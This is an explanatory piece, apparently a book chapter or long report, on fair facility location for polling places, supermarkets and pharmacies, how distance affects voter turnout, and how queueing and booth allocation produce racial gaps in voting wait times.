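The best site depends on k. Km 0 is best when k is below about 0.069, km 4 from there to about 0.32, and km 10 above that. A board could debate these choices, but it may not know about them because k is just a number in the software's settings file.

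The right value of k also depends on the unit of distance. Suppose an analyst sets k to 0.1 with distances in kilometres, and a colleague later converts the distances to miles but leaves k unchanged. A k of 0.1 per mile is only 0.062 per kilometre, so the best site moves from km 4 to km 0. The program gives no error, even though nobody intended to change how it balances the average against the worst off.

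Horton and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the planner for a unitless inequality aversion, usually between 0.5 and 2. They multiply it by a scaling factor, the sum of all distances divided by the sum of their squares, to get k. For the three towns, a planner who stays within the usual range will get km 0 at the low end and km 4 at the high end. The convention therefore rules out the worst-case answer here, km 10, without any argument against it.

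The scaling factor should come from the distances in the final plan, which the planner does not yet have. Horton and colleagues first estimate it from the distances to existing sites, solve the problem, and solve it again with the new distances if the estimate was poor. In an example as small as the three towns, the starting point can determine the answer. Suppose the county wants an inequality aversion of 0.8. If the current polling place is at km 0, k is 0.057 and the best site is km 0. If it is at km 4, k is 0.091 and the best site is km 4. Solving again changes neither answer.

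In real cities the effect on the score is much smaller. Horton and colleagues aimed for an aversion of 2 in a test on polling places. The first solution reflected aversions between 0.55 and 1.56, and the second came within 0.02 of the target, but their scores differed by less than 1% in every city. Plans with almost the same score can still open different buildings, so a small difference in score may matter to a neighbourhood.

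### Solving it for a whole city

Standard solvers need an objective that is a weighted sum of the decisions, and the Kolm-Pollak formula is not one. Horton and colleagues turn it into one in two steps. Taking the logarithm and dividing by k do not change which plan is best, so the planner can drop both and minimise

Σ exp(k × d(i))

The model assigns each neighbourhood to exactly one site, so a computer can calculate exp(k × distance) for every pairing of neighbourhood and site before the solver starts. The problem is then an ordinary p-median model with these values in place of the distances. With k at 0.1, a journey of 0 km counts as 1, 4 km as 1.49 and 20 km as 7.39.

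Horton and colleagues used this method to choose sites for one, five or ten new supermarkets in each of the 500 largest US cities, with an inequality aversion of 1. Their model kept existing supermarkets open and measured distances along walking routes. A computing cluster solved every case. Choosing ten sites in New York City took 146 minutes with the Kolm-Pollak objective, 141 with the average objective and 286 with the worst-case objective. On an ordinary laptop, solving with the p-centdian objective took about ten times as long as with Kolm-Pollak.

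They then compared the resulting plans with those that minimised average distance in the 348 cities where the laptop could solve every version of the p-centdian.

| New supermarkets | Kolm-Pollak: average distance | Kolm-Pollak: longest distance | p-centdian (γ = 0.1): average distance | p-centdian (γ = 0.1): longest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 m | −319 m | +27 m | −723 m |
| 5 | +5 m | −376 m | +33 m | −1,188 m |
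| 10 | +3 m | −429 m | +27 m | −1,226 m |

With ten new supermarkets, the Kolm-Pollak plans cut the longest walk by 429 m and added only 3 m to the average. The p-centdian plans cut the longest walk by almost three times as much but added about nine times as much to the average. The two settings reflect different degrees of inequality aversion, so these results do not show that either objective is better. Horton and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller γ would bring the p-centdian plans closer to the average objective.

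The small increase in the average walk is encouraging, but the test's design made a small increase likely. Existing supermarkets stayed open, so many people's walks could not get longer. The 348 cities also exclude the largest ones, which did not fit in the laptop's memory. And the average covers everyone, while the longest walk may affect only one census block. In a city of 200,000 people, an extra 3 m each adds up to about 600 km per trip.

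### Polling places and early voting sites

Horton and colleagues also tested the method on polling places in Salem, Richmond, Atlanta, Cincinnati and Baltimore. They kept the number of sites used in the 2016 or 2020 presidential election, from 8 in Salem to 256 in Cincinnati, and limited how many people each site could serve. The best plan improved the Kolm-Pollak equivalent by more than a mile in every city.

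A mile is a large gain, but it is a poor guide to what an election office could achieve. The solver could move every site, and Horton and colleagues note that moving a polling place can itself reduce turnout. They ran the test to check their scaling method. They also measured the gain against the sites actually used, so any sensible optimization would produce some of it, including one that minimized the average distance.

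Their study of early voting in Gwinnett County, Georgia, was closer to the choices officials face. The model selected from 157 possible sites and had to keep at least 10 of the 12 used in 2020 and 2022. Churches and fire stations were less suitable, so the model included a penalty that ruled them out unless they improved access enough. With 20 sites, the best plan without the penalty used eight of these buildings and had a Kolm-Pollak equivalent of 3,197 m. Adding the penalty cut the eight buildings to two and raised the equivalent to 3,263 m, while excluding them altogether raised it to 3,524 m. The number of sites mattered more, since the best plan with 12 sites scored 4,896 m.

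Horton and colleagues report that advocacy groups used the method to prepare for the 2024 presidential election in one Georgia county. *Geographic Access to Polling* (Skipper, 2025), a talk by one of the method's developers, presented a case study of early voting sites in DeKalb County, Georgia, in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Advocates can use such a model to criticise a county's plan or propose another, but they do not choose the sites.

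### What fairness can cost

Economists and operations researchers call the loss of total benefit from choosing a fairer plan the price of fairness. It is the share of the largest possible total that the planner gives up. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, studied how large it can be when a planner divides benefits among n parties and maximises

Σ u^(1−a)/(1−a)

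Here u is a party's benefit and a is the inequality aversion. When a is 0, the planner maximises the total benefit. As a approaches 1, the objective becomes proportional fairness, and the planner rejects any change whose percentage losses add up to more than its percentage gains. As a grows without limit, the planner gives priority to the worst-off party.

In the worst case, the share of the total benefit that remains shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−a/(a+1)), where n is the number of parties. Quadrupling the number of parties halves the guaranteed share under proportional fairness and cuts it to about a quarter under absolute priority for the worst off. With thousands of parties, almost the whole benefit could be lost.

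Fairness reduces the total benefit much less when there are few parties. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) proved in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that proportional fairness between two parties reduces the total by at most 6.7% if each could get the same maximum benefit, improving on an earlier limit of 8.6%. The possible loss grows as those maximum benefits become more unequal, and it is largest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. These limits describe worst cases, and actual losses may be smaller. Cao and colleagues cite a study of kidney exchange that found only a small loss from fairness in the standard model.

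A county cannot apply these percentages directly to polling places. The proofs assume that a planner can choose a mixture of any two allocations, but a county cannot open half a polling place in each of two towns. The theory also deals with benefits, whereas travel is a burden. A plan can lose at most 100% of a benefit, but it can make the average journey many times longer. If 99 people live in one place and one person lives 20 km away, moving the site from the 99 people to the halfway point raises the average journey from 0.2 km to 10 km.

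Converting distance into a benefit does not solve the problem. Suppose the planner defines each person's benefit as 30 km minus their journey. Moving the three towns' polling place from km 0 to km 10 then reduces the total benefit by 21%. If the planner uses 100 km instead of 30 km, the same move reduces it by 6%.

### When fairness is cheap

Shortening the longest journey can add much less to the average when there are more sites. With one polling place for the three towns, reducing the longest journey from 20 km to 10 km adds 5.6 km to the average. With two, opening sites at km 0 and km 4 gives the lowest average but leaves a longest journey of 16 km. Moving the second site from km 4 to km 10 cuts the longest journey to 10 km and adds only 0.6 km to the average, because the 60 people at km 0 keep their own site. The supermarket results fit this pattern. As the number of new supermarkets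 rose from one to ten, the Kolm-Pollak plans cut more from the longest walk and added less to the average.

Fairness also worsens the average very little when many plans have almost the same average, since the planner can then pick the one that is best for remote residents. This is more likely in a dense city with hundreds of suitable buildings than in a rural county with three. Fairness worsens the average much more when most people live in one place, a few live far away, and the budget covers only one or two sites. A high inequality aversion increases this effect. A rural county may therefore benefit more from a second site, or from a different service such as voting by mail, than from a better objective for its only polling place.

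Bertsimas and colleagues recommend setting the inequality aversion once, as a long-term policy, instead of adjusting it for each decision. They had in mind airlines competing for landing slots, but the argument also applies to a county board choosing where to put a polling place. If board members set the inequality aversion after seeing the maps, they can pick the value that puts the polling place in their own district.

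### Offering several plans

A planner could prepare several plans instead of choosing a single objective. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) define a portfolio as a set of plans that includes, for every objective in a chosen family, at least one plan that scores within a fixed factor of the best possible.

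Their method works for families of objectives that range from the sum of the groups' distances to the largest group's distance. It starts with the best plan for the sum and gradually shifts the objective towards the maximum. Each time the best achievable score has fallen by a set factor, it adds the current plan to the portfolio. With n groups, the sum is at most n times the maximum, so the method needs few steps. With 16 groups and an exact solver, it needs at most five plans to include one within a factor of two of the best for each objective in the family.

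Gupta and colleagues tested the idea by adding ten pharmacies to 206 existing ones in Mississippi. They divided residents into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. They called an area a "medical desert" if its poverty rate was above 20% and it was more than 2 miles (urban) or 10 miles (rural) from a chain pharmacy. Every plan in the portfolio reduced the number of deserts from 348 to about 300.

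The plans affected individual groups very differently. For poor rural residents of the fourth district, minimising the sum cut the average distance by 14%, while minimising the maximum cut it by less than 1%. For poor rural residents of the second district, the cuts were 12% and 19% respectively. Reporting only the number of deserts would have hidden these differences, because that number was almost the same under both plans.

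A portfolio is small only because the family of objectives is limited. If residents may argue for any set of weights on the groups, the number of plans needed can grow exponentially with the number of groups. A small portfolio can also leave out a plan that matters. For the three towns, a portfolio of only km 0 and km 10 comes within about 11% of the best p-centdian score for every value of γ, but it omits km 4, the only site that gives groups X and Y the same average journey.

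## How much does distance reduce voting, and would maximising turnout be fair?

A planner who minimises distance treats a long journey as a harm in itself. An election office might care more about whether people vote, and could tell the optimiser to maximise turnout instead. The office would need to know how much each extra mile reduces turnout. That is hard to measure because people who live near a polling place differ from people who live far away. For example, many polling places are in schools, and parents of school-age children, who often live nearby, tend to vote less than other adults.

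### Comparing neighbours across a border

In *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026) avoided this problem by comparing neighbours. They collected 2018 records for more than 15 million registered voters in Pennsylvania and Georgia and studied about 14,000 borders between precincts. These borders often run along a street, so people on opposite sides live in the same neighbourhood but vote in different buildings. They left out borders that also divide towns, school districts or legislative districts, because residents on either side might differ in other ways.

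They used a regression discontinuity design. They lined voters up by distance from the border, with the people who had the shorter journey on one side, and fitted a line to the voting rates on each side. The gap between the two lines at the border measures the effect of the longer journey. In Pennsylvania, people just across the border had to travel 0.38 miles further and were about 1.08 percentage points less likely to vote in person, a loss of 2.8 points per mile. In Georgia, the extra journey was 1.04 miles and the loss was 1.4 points per mile.

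The comparison works only if the neighbours are alike. Bagwe and colleagues checked twelve characteristics in each state, including age, income and car ownership. They found only small differences, none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Overall turnout fell by 2.6 points per mile in Pennsylvania, where voters needed an excuse to vote absentee. In Georgia, where they did not, absentee ballots made up for nearly all the lost in-person votes, and the data rule out a fall in turnout of more than about 1 point per mile. Georgia also had three weeks of early in-person voting, which its records class as absentee voting, so many of these people probably went to an early voting site, although Bagwe and colleagues describe the change as a switch to voting by mail.

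### Why earlier estimates disagree

Earlier estimates of how much distance reduces turnout ranged from no effect to 12 percentage points per mile. In *A Precinct Too Far*, Cantoni (2020) compared homes on either side of precinct borders in Minneapolis and eight Massachusetts municipalities. An extra quarter of a mile cut turnout by 1 to 3 points, or 4 to 12 points per mile. Tomkins, Yao and colleagues (2021) compared people who lived on the same residential block but voted in different places. Bagwe and colleagues report that this approach gave an estimate of 1.55 points per mile across ten states.

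Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, studied Los Angeles County's decision to merge precincts before California's 2003 recall election. In-person voting fell by 3.03 percentage points and absentee voting rose by 1.18, so turnout fell by 1.85. Both the longer journey and having to find a new site contributed. Bagwe and colleagues calculate that distance alone accounted for about 1 point per mile. Yoder (2018) and Clinton and colleagues (2021) followed North Carolina voters over time and found no effect of distance.

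Geography explains part of the disagreement. The average distance to a polling place was 0.36 miles in Cantoni's cities but 1.9 miles in the Georgia border sample. Bagwe and colleagues found that in Philadelphia alone, where the average was 0.38 miles, in-person voting fell by 7.6 points per mile, well within Cantoni's range.

The estimate also depends on the method. Bagwe and colleagues applied an approach like Cantoni's to all of Pennsylvania and found that turnout fell by only 0.6 percentage points per mile. That approach gives more weight to borders where journeys differ a lot, and voters in those places seem to respond least to an extra mile.

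Studies of polling places that move also measure the effect of having to find the new site. In Pennsylvania, Bagwe and colleagues found that a move of more than half a mile cut turnout by about 1 percentage point, separate from any effect of a change in distance. Tomkins and colleagues found that people assigned to a new polling place voted less in person on Election Day but largely made up for it by voting in other ways. Habit may also hide the effect of distance, because people who have voted regularly at a nearby site may keep voting for a while after it moves. Bagwe and colleagues followed voters over time, as the North Carolina studies had, and also found no loss of turnout from greater distance.

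These explanations are plausible but incomplete. Bagwe and colleagues also repeated Cantoni's analysis on blocks in Pennsylvania and Georgia that resembled his. They got 2.8 points per mile from a larger sample and 13 from a smaller one, though the second figure was too imprecise to be very useful. A county cannot assume that any one of these published numbers applies locally.

### The nearest voters respond most

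Bagwe and colleagues divided Pennsylvania's border areas into four equal groups by how far people lived from their polling place.

| Group | Average distance | Change in in-person voting per extra mile | Change in turnout per extra mile | Share who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | 0.35 miles | −7.7 points | −7.5 points | 53% |
| Second quarter | 0.54 miles | −2.2 points | −1.6 points | 58% |
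| Third quarter | 0.90 miles | −1.5 points | −1.6 points | 62% |
| Farthest quarter | 1.72 miles | −0.9 points | −0.5 points | 65% |

Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero for the farthest quarter. In Georgia, the nearest voters also responded most, but in-person voting still fell by 1.2 points per mile among the farthest quarter.

Walking is the likely reason, since an extra mile takes 20 minutes on foot at three miles an hour but two minutes in a car at thirty. Bagwe and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that everyone within a mile of the polling place walked and everyone else drove. Under that assumption, each extra minute of travel reduced in-person voting by about half a percentage point in each of Pennsylvania's three nearest groups. They had no records of how people travelled, so this evidence is only suggestive.

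The small average effect among distant voters may also hide a large effect on the few who cannot drive. Democracy Docket's *Got Wheels?* reports that people without a car vote less than people with one, even in the same apartment building. The difference is larger where getting to the polls without a car takes longer.

Even the farthest quarter lived fairly close to their polling places. The researchers dropped anyone more than ten miles away, to remove errors in the address data, and 95% of the Pennsylvania border sample lived in urban areas, compared with 80% of all registered voters. In the three-town example, the residents of km 20 live more than 12 miles from km 0, so the study can't be used to estimate how many votes their county would lose by putting the polling place at km 0.

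### What a turnout-maximising planner would do

Suppose that person i would vote with probability a(i) if the polling place were next door, and that each mile reduces this probability by b(i). The turnout objective is to choose sites that maximise

Σ [a(i) − b(i) × d(i)]

The planner cannot change a(i), so maximising turnout is the same as minimising the sum of b(i) × d(i). If distance affected everyone's voting equally, this would be the average objective. Otherwise it is a weighted average that gives more weight to people whose voting depends more on distance. In Pennsylvania those people already live close to their polling place, so maximising turnout gives more weight to people with short journeys, the opposite of the Kolm-Pollak equivalent.

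Suppose a county can afford one more polling place and must choose between two neighbourhoods, each with 1,000 registered voters. One resembles the nearest quarter in the table and the other the farthest. In either one, the site would shorten every voter's journey by a quarter of a mile. It would add about 19 votes in the near neighbourhood (1,000 × 0.25 × 7.5%) and about one in the far neighbourhood (1,000 × 0.25 × 0.5%). Even a polling place at every voter's door in the far neighbourhood would add only nine votes. A county using the turnout objective would therefore choose the near neighbourhood, while one using the worst-case objective would choose the far one.

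These estimates are uncertain, but the choice is fairly robust. Even if the true effects were at the ends of their 95% ranges least favourable to the near neighbourhood, the new site would add about 12 votes there and five in the other neighbourhood.

The plan seems to reward people who already have the best service, but they also vote least. In the table, 53% of the nearest quarter voted, compared with 65% of the farthest. Pennsylvanians in poorer areas tend to live closer to their polling place, and Bagwe and colleagues found that an extra mile cut in-person voting by 4.3 points in the poorer half of areas and 1.6 in the richer half. A plan that widened the gap in distance could therefore make turnout more equal.

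Maximising turnout could also help one party. In Pennsylvania, an extra mile cut in-person voting by 3.9 points among registered Democrats and 1.0 among registered Republicans. Democrats tend to live closer to their polling places, so party itself may not be the cause. But the effect on an election would be the same either way, and a planner could produce it without putting any party data into the model.

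The planner also has to decide how to set each person's b(i). Bagwe and colleagues base it on how far the person lives from the current polling place, which can favour leaving sites where they are. Suppose two towns of 1,000 voters lie a mile apart and the polling place is in the first. According to the turnout figures in the table, moving it to the second town would gain 16 votes there and lose 75 in the first, so the planner would leave it where it is. If the polling place had started in the second town, the same calculation would have kept it there. A model that applied the same curve of turnout against distance to every voter would rate the two sites equally.

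A better reason to avoid unnecessary moves is that voters have to find the new site. If this lowered turnout by one point, the move would have to bring voters almost 0.4 miles closer to make up for it, at Pennsylvania's average loss of 2.6 points per mile. The model that Bagwe and colleagues used to choose sites does not include this effect.

### How many votes better sites could add

For each Pennsylvania precinct, Bagwe and colleagues listed the public schools, libraries, police stations and places of worship and chose the building with the highest predicted turnout. The existing polling place was the best choice in about 70% of precincts. They predict that moving the others would add 442,000 votes statewide, or 5 percentage points of turnout, and that using the best two buildings in every precinct that has at least two would add 1.3 million votes, or 13 points.

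Those gains are too large to follow from the estimated effects of distance. The model uses straight-line distances, for which the loss per mile is somewhat greater. Multiplying each group's loss per mile by its average distance implies that turnout would rise by about 1.1 points if every voter in the border sample lived at the polling place. Longer rural journeys would raise that figure somewhat, but moving a minority of polling places to other buildings in the same precincts cannot plausibly add 5 points.

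Earlier drafts of the paper had much smaller gains, as did Cantoni's simulations.

| Source | Change to polling places | Predicted rise in turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Bagwe and colleagues (2022 draft) | Best location for each precinct | 0.2 points |
| Bagwe and colleagues (2023 draft) | Best existing building | 0.4 points |
| Bagwe and colleagues (2023 draft) | Twice as many sites | 2.6 points |
| Bagwe and colleagues (2026) | Best existing building | 5 points |
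| Bagwe and colleagues (2026) | Twice as many sites, where possible | 13 points |
| Cantoni | Same sites, redrawn precincts | 0.2–0.4 points |
| Cantoni | No effect of distance at all | 1.6–4 points |

The 2023 draft and the published paper have nearly the same estimates of how Pennsylvanians respond to distance, so those estimates cannot explain why the turnout gain from better-located polling places rose from 0.4 percentage points in the draft to 5 in the paper. An election office would be wise to expect a gain closer to 0.4 points. Even small gains could matter in a close race. The 2022 draft's gain of 0.2 points amounted to 15,852 votes, about a third of Donald Trump's winning margin in Pennsylvania in 2016.

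The gains may now be even smaller, because Pennsylvania introduced voting by mail without an excuse in 2019. If its voters now switch to other ways of voting as readily as Georgia's did, moving polling places would barely affect turnout. But voters may take time to adapt. Minnesota dropped its excuse requirement in 2014, and Cantoni found no immediate reduction in the effect of distance there. Georgia had allowed absentee voting without an excuse since 2005, which gave its voters 13 years to get used to it.

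Bagwe and colleagues do not break down the predicted gains by race, and they had individual records of race only for Georgia. They found no significant difference there in how distance affected overall turnout among white, Black and Hispanic voters. Unlike the other two groups, Hispanic voters did not make up for lost in-person votes with absentee ballots, but the estimates for them are imprecise.

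Cantoni found larger differences between areas. In the 2014 midterm election, an extra mile to the polling place reduced the number of ballots cast by about 24% in areas with a high minority population and about 6% in other areas. He found no such difference in the 2012 presidential election. Areas with more minority residents also tended to have lower incomes and fewer cars, and he could not separate the effects of minority share, income and car ownership.

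In his simulations, redrawing precincts to minimise average distance raised turnout slightly but did not narrow the turnout gap between areas with high and low minority populations. Removing the effect of distance altogether would have narrowed the gap by 11–13% in non-presidential elections. A planner who wants to close that gap has to include it in the objective or set a limit on it.

### Turnout or a right to access

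The case for maximising turnout is that it serves the purpose of an election. Cantoni argues that a democracy's legitimacy depends on the people choosing their representatives, and that low participation usually means unequal participation. On this view, a planner should care about distance only as far as it keeps people from voting. Maximising turnout can also give extra weight to people without cars, whose difficulties are not counted in a worst-case objective based on distance.

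Maximising turnout gives no weight to burdens that people overcome. If the residents of a remote town are determined enough to drive 15 miles to vote in every election, a closer site would add no votes, so the planner has no reason to provide one. A neighbourhood where people have given up on voting could fare just as badly, because a new site might add few votes at first. If they gave up because of years of poor service, the planner would be using the effects of that poor service to justify continuing it.

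The answer also depends on which elections the planner counts. *The Downstream Consequences of Long Waits* reports that each extra hour in line lowers a voter's chance of voting in the next election by one percentage point. A model of a single election would leave out this loss.

The alternative is to treat access as an entitlement. The state owes every citizen a reasonable opportunity to vote, whether or not they use it, just as a household is entitled to fire protection even if its house never burns down. Someone who doesn't vote this year still has an interest in being able to, and can fairly object if the county moves their polling place 15 miles away because they were unlikely to vote.

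An entitlement needs a limit, though, because requiring the county to make the longest journey as short as possible would bring back the worst-case objective. A limit on travel time, using the transport people actually have, would serve the entitlement's purpose better than a limit on distance.

A county can combine the two ideas by making the entitlement a constraint and turnout the objective. It might require that everyone be able to reach a polling place within 30 minutes, then choose the plan with the highest predicted turnout among those that comply. The 30-minute limit is a political choice, and a very remote household might need a different service, such as a mobile polling place. The constraint should come first because the turnout estimates vary so much between places and are so uninformative about remote voters. If the estimates are wrong, the county may miss out on some votes,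 but nobody will lose a reasonable chance to vote because they were predicted not to use it.

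## Why do some voters wait longer, and what should a plan equalise?

A limit on how far voters travel doesn't control how long they wait at the polling place. People in two neighbourhoods can live equally close to their sites and still spend very different amounts of time voting. American researchers have repeatedly found longer waits in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. A planner who wants to correct this has to decide what to equalise, because providing equal machines per voter can require a very different plan from providing equal waits.

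### Measuring waits from phone signals

Most evidence on waits comes from surveys, and voters may misremember how long they stood in line. *Racial Disparities in Voting Wait Times* (Chen, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) instead uses smartphone location records from the 2016 presidential election. Many apps log a phone's position at intervals ranging from seconds to several minutes.

Chen and colleagues started with 5.2 million phones. They kept those that came within 60 metres of a polling place on Election Day and sent at least one signal from inside the building. They dropped phones that had also spent time there in the week before or after, since the owners might live or work there, and phones that stayed more than two hours, since the owners might be poll workers. This left 154,489 likely voters at 43,413 polling places in 46 states.

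The signals give a range for each visit. Suppose a phone is elsewhere at 8:20, at the polling place from 8:23 to 8:37, and gone by 8:40. The visit lasted between 14 and 20 minutes, so Chen and colleagues would record the midpoint, 17. This includes the time spent marking the ballot. The average visit took 19 minutes, and 18% took more than 30. State averages correlated strongly with those from a large survey (0.86), which gives some support to both methods.

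They then compared the length of visits with the racial makeup of the census block group around each polling place. Visits in entirely Black neighbourhoods took 29% longer than in entirely white ones, a difference of about five minutes, and were 74% more likely to exceed 30 minutes. Few neighbourhoods are entirely Black, so these figures come from extending a line fitted to all neighbourhoods. The tenth of neighbourhoods with the largest Black share averaged 58% Black. Visits there took 19% longer than in the tenth with the smallest share and were 49% more likely to exceed 30 minutes.

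Slower elections in the counties where Black voters live explain at most part of the gap in waiting times. When Chen and colleagues compared polling places in the same county and adjusted for population, density and poverty, the gap fell from 5.23 minutes to 3.27. More than half of it therefore lay within counties, where a single election office often decides how many machines and workers each site receives.

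### Why the gap exists

Chen and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. People with inflexible jobs may have to vote at the busiest times, but adjusting for the hour of arrival reduced the within-county gap only from 3.27 minutes to 3.10. The gap was no larger in Republican areas. Strict identification laws, early voting, income inequality and segregation did not explain it either.

When Chen and colleagues compared polling places in the same state, the gap was 4.8 minutes over the whole day but only 2.2 minutes among people who arrived at 9 a.m. or later. This would make sense if sites in Black neighbourhoods had enough staff and equipment for a quiet afternoon but not for the morning rush.

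Polling places in Black neighbourhoods did not have noticeably more registered voters, but the gap in waiting times was wider at large sites. It was 3.7 minutes at a site with 1,150 registered voters and 7 minutes at one with 5,242. Chen and colleagues took this as another sign that a shortage of resources might be to blame, but they could not test it directly because they had no records of the machines or workers at each site.

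Pettigrew (2017), in *Long Lines and Voter Purges*, compared 6,600 precincts in Florida, Maryland and South Carolina in 2012. Mostly white precincts had fewer registered voters per machine and per poll worker than mostly minority ones. He gives the differences as 20 and 90 voters, but his summaries are inconsistent about which figure applies to machines and which to poll workers.

Pettigrew also used surveys from four elections between 2006 and 2014 to compare waits across ZIP codes. Nationally, voters in entirely non-white areas waited about 14 minutes longer than voters in entirely white areas. Within the same election jurisdiction, the gap was about 8 minutes. More than half of the gap was therefore local, and Chen and colleagues found the same using different data. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Waiting to Vote* found that counties with fewer polling places, machines and workers per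 Election Day voter had longer waits in 2018.

All of this evidence is correlational, so it does not show how much a county would shorten its lines by moving machines. The phone data would also count someone who saw a long line and left after five minutes as a short visit, and would miss anyone who stayed at home. The racial gaps that Chen and colleagues estimated for individual congressional districts barely correlated with those from the survey (0.07), so their method is much better at measuring the national gap than at finding the districts that most need help.

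### Has the gap closed?

The gap persisted after 2016. In *New BPC Report on Polling Place Lines*, Goldberg reports that voters in a study of the 2018 midterms waited an average of 8.9 minutes, and significantly longer in precincts with many minority voters. *Written Testimony of Dr. Stephen Pettigrew* (2021) reports that about 23% of Black voters and 17% of white voters waited more than half an hour in 2020.

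In 2024 the difference disappeared from the main national survey. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab found that 13.0% of white voters, 13.1% of Black voters and 13.6% of Hispanic voters waited more than 30 minutes. These national figures do not show that every county now treats its neighbourhoods equally. The survey covered 10,200 registered voters, so it probably included only several hundred Black people who voted in person. A sample that small could easily have missed a gap of two or three percentage points, though probably not one as large as in 2020.

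In Alaska, Delaware, Indiana, North Carolina and Oklahoma, more than 20% of in-person voters still waited over half an hour. Indiana had also been among the slowest states in the 2016 phone data, but Delaware had been among the fastest. Some of that change may be chance, because the survey had only 200 respondents per state, including people who voted by mail or not at all. Pew Research Center (2024) found that urban and suburban voters were each about 10 percentage points more likely than rural voters to wait more than 10 minutes.

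The November 2026 midterms seem to have gone well overall. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) reported only sporadic problems, and *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) described a survey of 7,692 voters taken the week after the election. But general satisfaction is a poor measure of wait times, because a few very slow sites would barely affect a national survey.

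### How a line forms

Suppose one check-in desk can serve 60 voters an hour. A line will form even if fewer than 60 arrive each hour, because people come at random and some take longer to check in than others. When nobody is there, the desk sits idle, and that time cannot be used to serve voters who arrive later.

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait in hours as

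λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number of people the desk can serve per hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Average wait at one desk |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 minute |
| 50 | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 59 minutes |

Increasing arrivals from 50 to 57, or by 14%, almost quadruples the wait. A small staff shortage that hardly affects waits at a quiet site can therefore lengthen them greatly at a busy one.

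Larger sites have an advantage because their desks share a line, so no desk is idle while people wait. With two desks and 100 arrivals an hour, the average wait is about 2.3 minutes, less than half the wait at a single desk with 50 arrivals an hour. Both sites have the same number of voters per desk, so a county that equalises that ratio will tend to give people at small sites longer waits.

These formulas describe a steady state, in which arrivals and service have continued at constant average rates long enough for the average wait to settle. With one desk, settling takes a couple of hours at 50 arrivals an hour and roughly a day at 57, which is longer than the polls are open. Arrival rates also vary during Election Day. Chen and colleagues found that nearly twice as many people voted between 7 and 8 a.m. as between noon and 1 p.m.

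Suppose 600 people vote over a 12-hour day, an average of 50 an hour, at one desk that can serve 60 an hour. If 90 arrive in each of the first two hours and 42 in each hour after that, 60 people will be in line when the rush ends, and the last of them will wait an hour. The line will take another three hours and 20 minutes to clear. Even without random variation, the average wait for the day is 16 minutes instead of 5, and 27% of voters wait more than half an hour. A planner who looked only at average arrivals for the day would think the site had plenty of capacity.

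### Machines, average waits and maximum waits

Voters who have checked in also need a booth where they can mark their ballots, and longer ballots take more time to mark. A town with a long list of local questions needs more booths than one voting only for a governor. If every booth is full, voters who have checked in cannot move on, and the line backs up to the door.

Suppose a county has 12 booths for two polling places, North and South, and 60 voters arrive at each at a steady rate over one busy hour. North's ballot takes 5 minutes and South's takes 10, so a booth can serve 12 people an hour in North but only 6 in South. If each polling place gets six booths, South can serve 36 people in that hour, leaving 24 still in line at the end. The last person to arrive will wait 40 minutes.

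| Booths in North and South | Longest wait in North | Longest wait in South | Average wait for all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0 minutes | 40 minutes | 10.0 minutes |
| 5 and 7 | 0 minutes | 26 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 4 and 8 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

If the county wants the same number of machines per voter, it will choose six booths for each site. This rule is easy to check and needs no forecast of waits, but it leaves South with a long line while North has more booths than it can use. The rule would work well if the two ballots took the same time. If both took seven and a half minutes, six booths each would also give the lowest average wait and equal waits at the two sites.

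Five booths in North and seven in South give the lowest average wait. Pettigrew's research on later turnout gives some support to minimising the average. Using individual records, he estimated that each extra hour in line lowers a person's chance of voting next time by one percentage point. He also studied precincts in Florida and Boston, where longer lines in 2012 were followed by lower turnout in 2014. He calculated that the 2012 lines kept nearly 200,000 people from voting in 2014. If every extra hour has the same effect, the number of lost votes depends on the total time people spend waiting, so minimising the average wait also minimises the number of lost votes. The estimate does not count people who leave the line without voting, and they may be more sensitive to very long waits.

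In *The Call for Equity* (2013), Yang, Allen, Fry and Kelton proposed minimising the range of waits, the difference between the longest and shortest precinct waits. That objective favours giving North four booths and South eight, which makes their waits equal. Compared with the plan that has the lowest average wait, South's longest wait falls by 11 minutes and North's rises by 15.

The range has the same weakness as the parity objective for distance. If the county put three booths in North and six in South and left the other three in a warehouse, the last person to arrive at each site would wait 40 minutes. The range would be zero, so this plan would tie with the one that uses all 12 booths. A planner who minimises the range should at least require the county to use all its booths.

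A fourth option is to cap waits, for example at the 30 minutes that the Presidential Commission on Election Administration recommended in 2014. The number is partly a convention, but Pettigrew cites survey evidence that the typical American thinks a wait becomes unacceptable between 30 and 60 minutes. A 30-minute cap rules out the plan of six booths each, because some people in South would wait 40 minutes. Both of the other plans meet the cap, so it does not help the county choose between them.

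A reasonable approach is to minimise the average wait subject to the 30-minute limit, which gives North five booths and South seven. This protects everyone from the longest waits without making anyone wait longer just to equalise the figures. The strongest objection is that the same people may wait longer at every election. Pettigrew notes that states with long waits in one election tend to have them in the next. If South is also a minority neighbourhood that the county has served badly for years, its residents have good reason to prefer the plan with equal waits, and the minute it adds to the average is small enough to accept.

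### A simulation in Georgia

Georgia law requires counties to provide at least one voting booth per 250 registered voters, though officials may depart from this for relevant reasons. Spence, Cañedo and Nazzal (2024), in *Using Simulation to Address Inequality and Variability in Elections*, tested the rule on 20 polling places in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. They used a simulation, a program that generates random arrivals and tracks each voter through the building, because it can include the rushes that simple queueing formulas leave out.

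The arrivals followed hourly records from the 2022 midterms. Check-in took an average of 2 minutes, marking the ballot took 8, and scanning it took 30 to 60 seconds. Each site had one scanner, which stopped for 10 to 15 minutes after every 250 ballots while workers emptied it.

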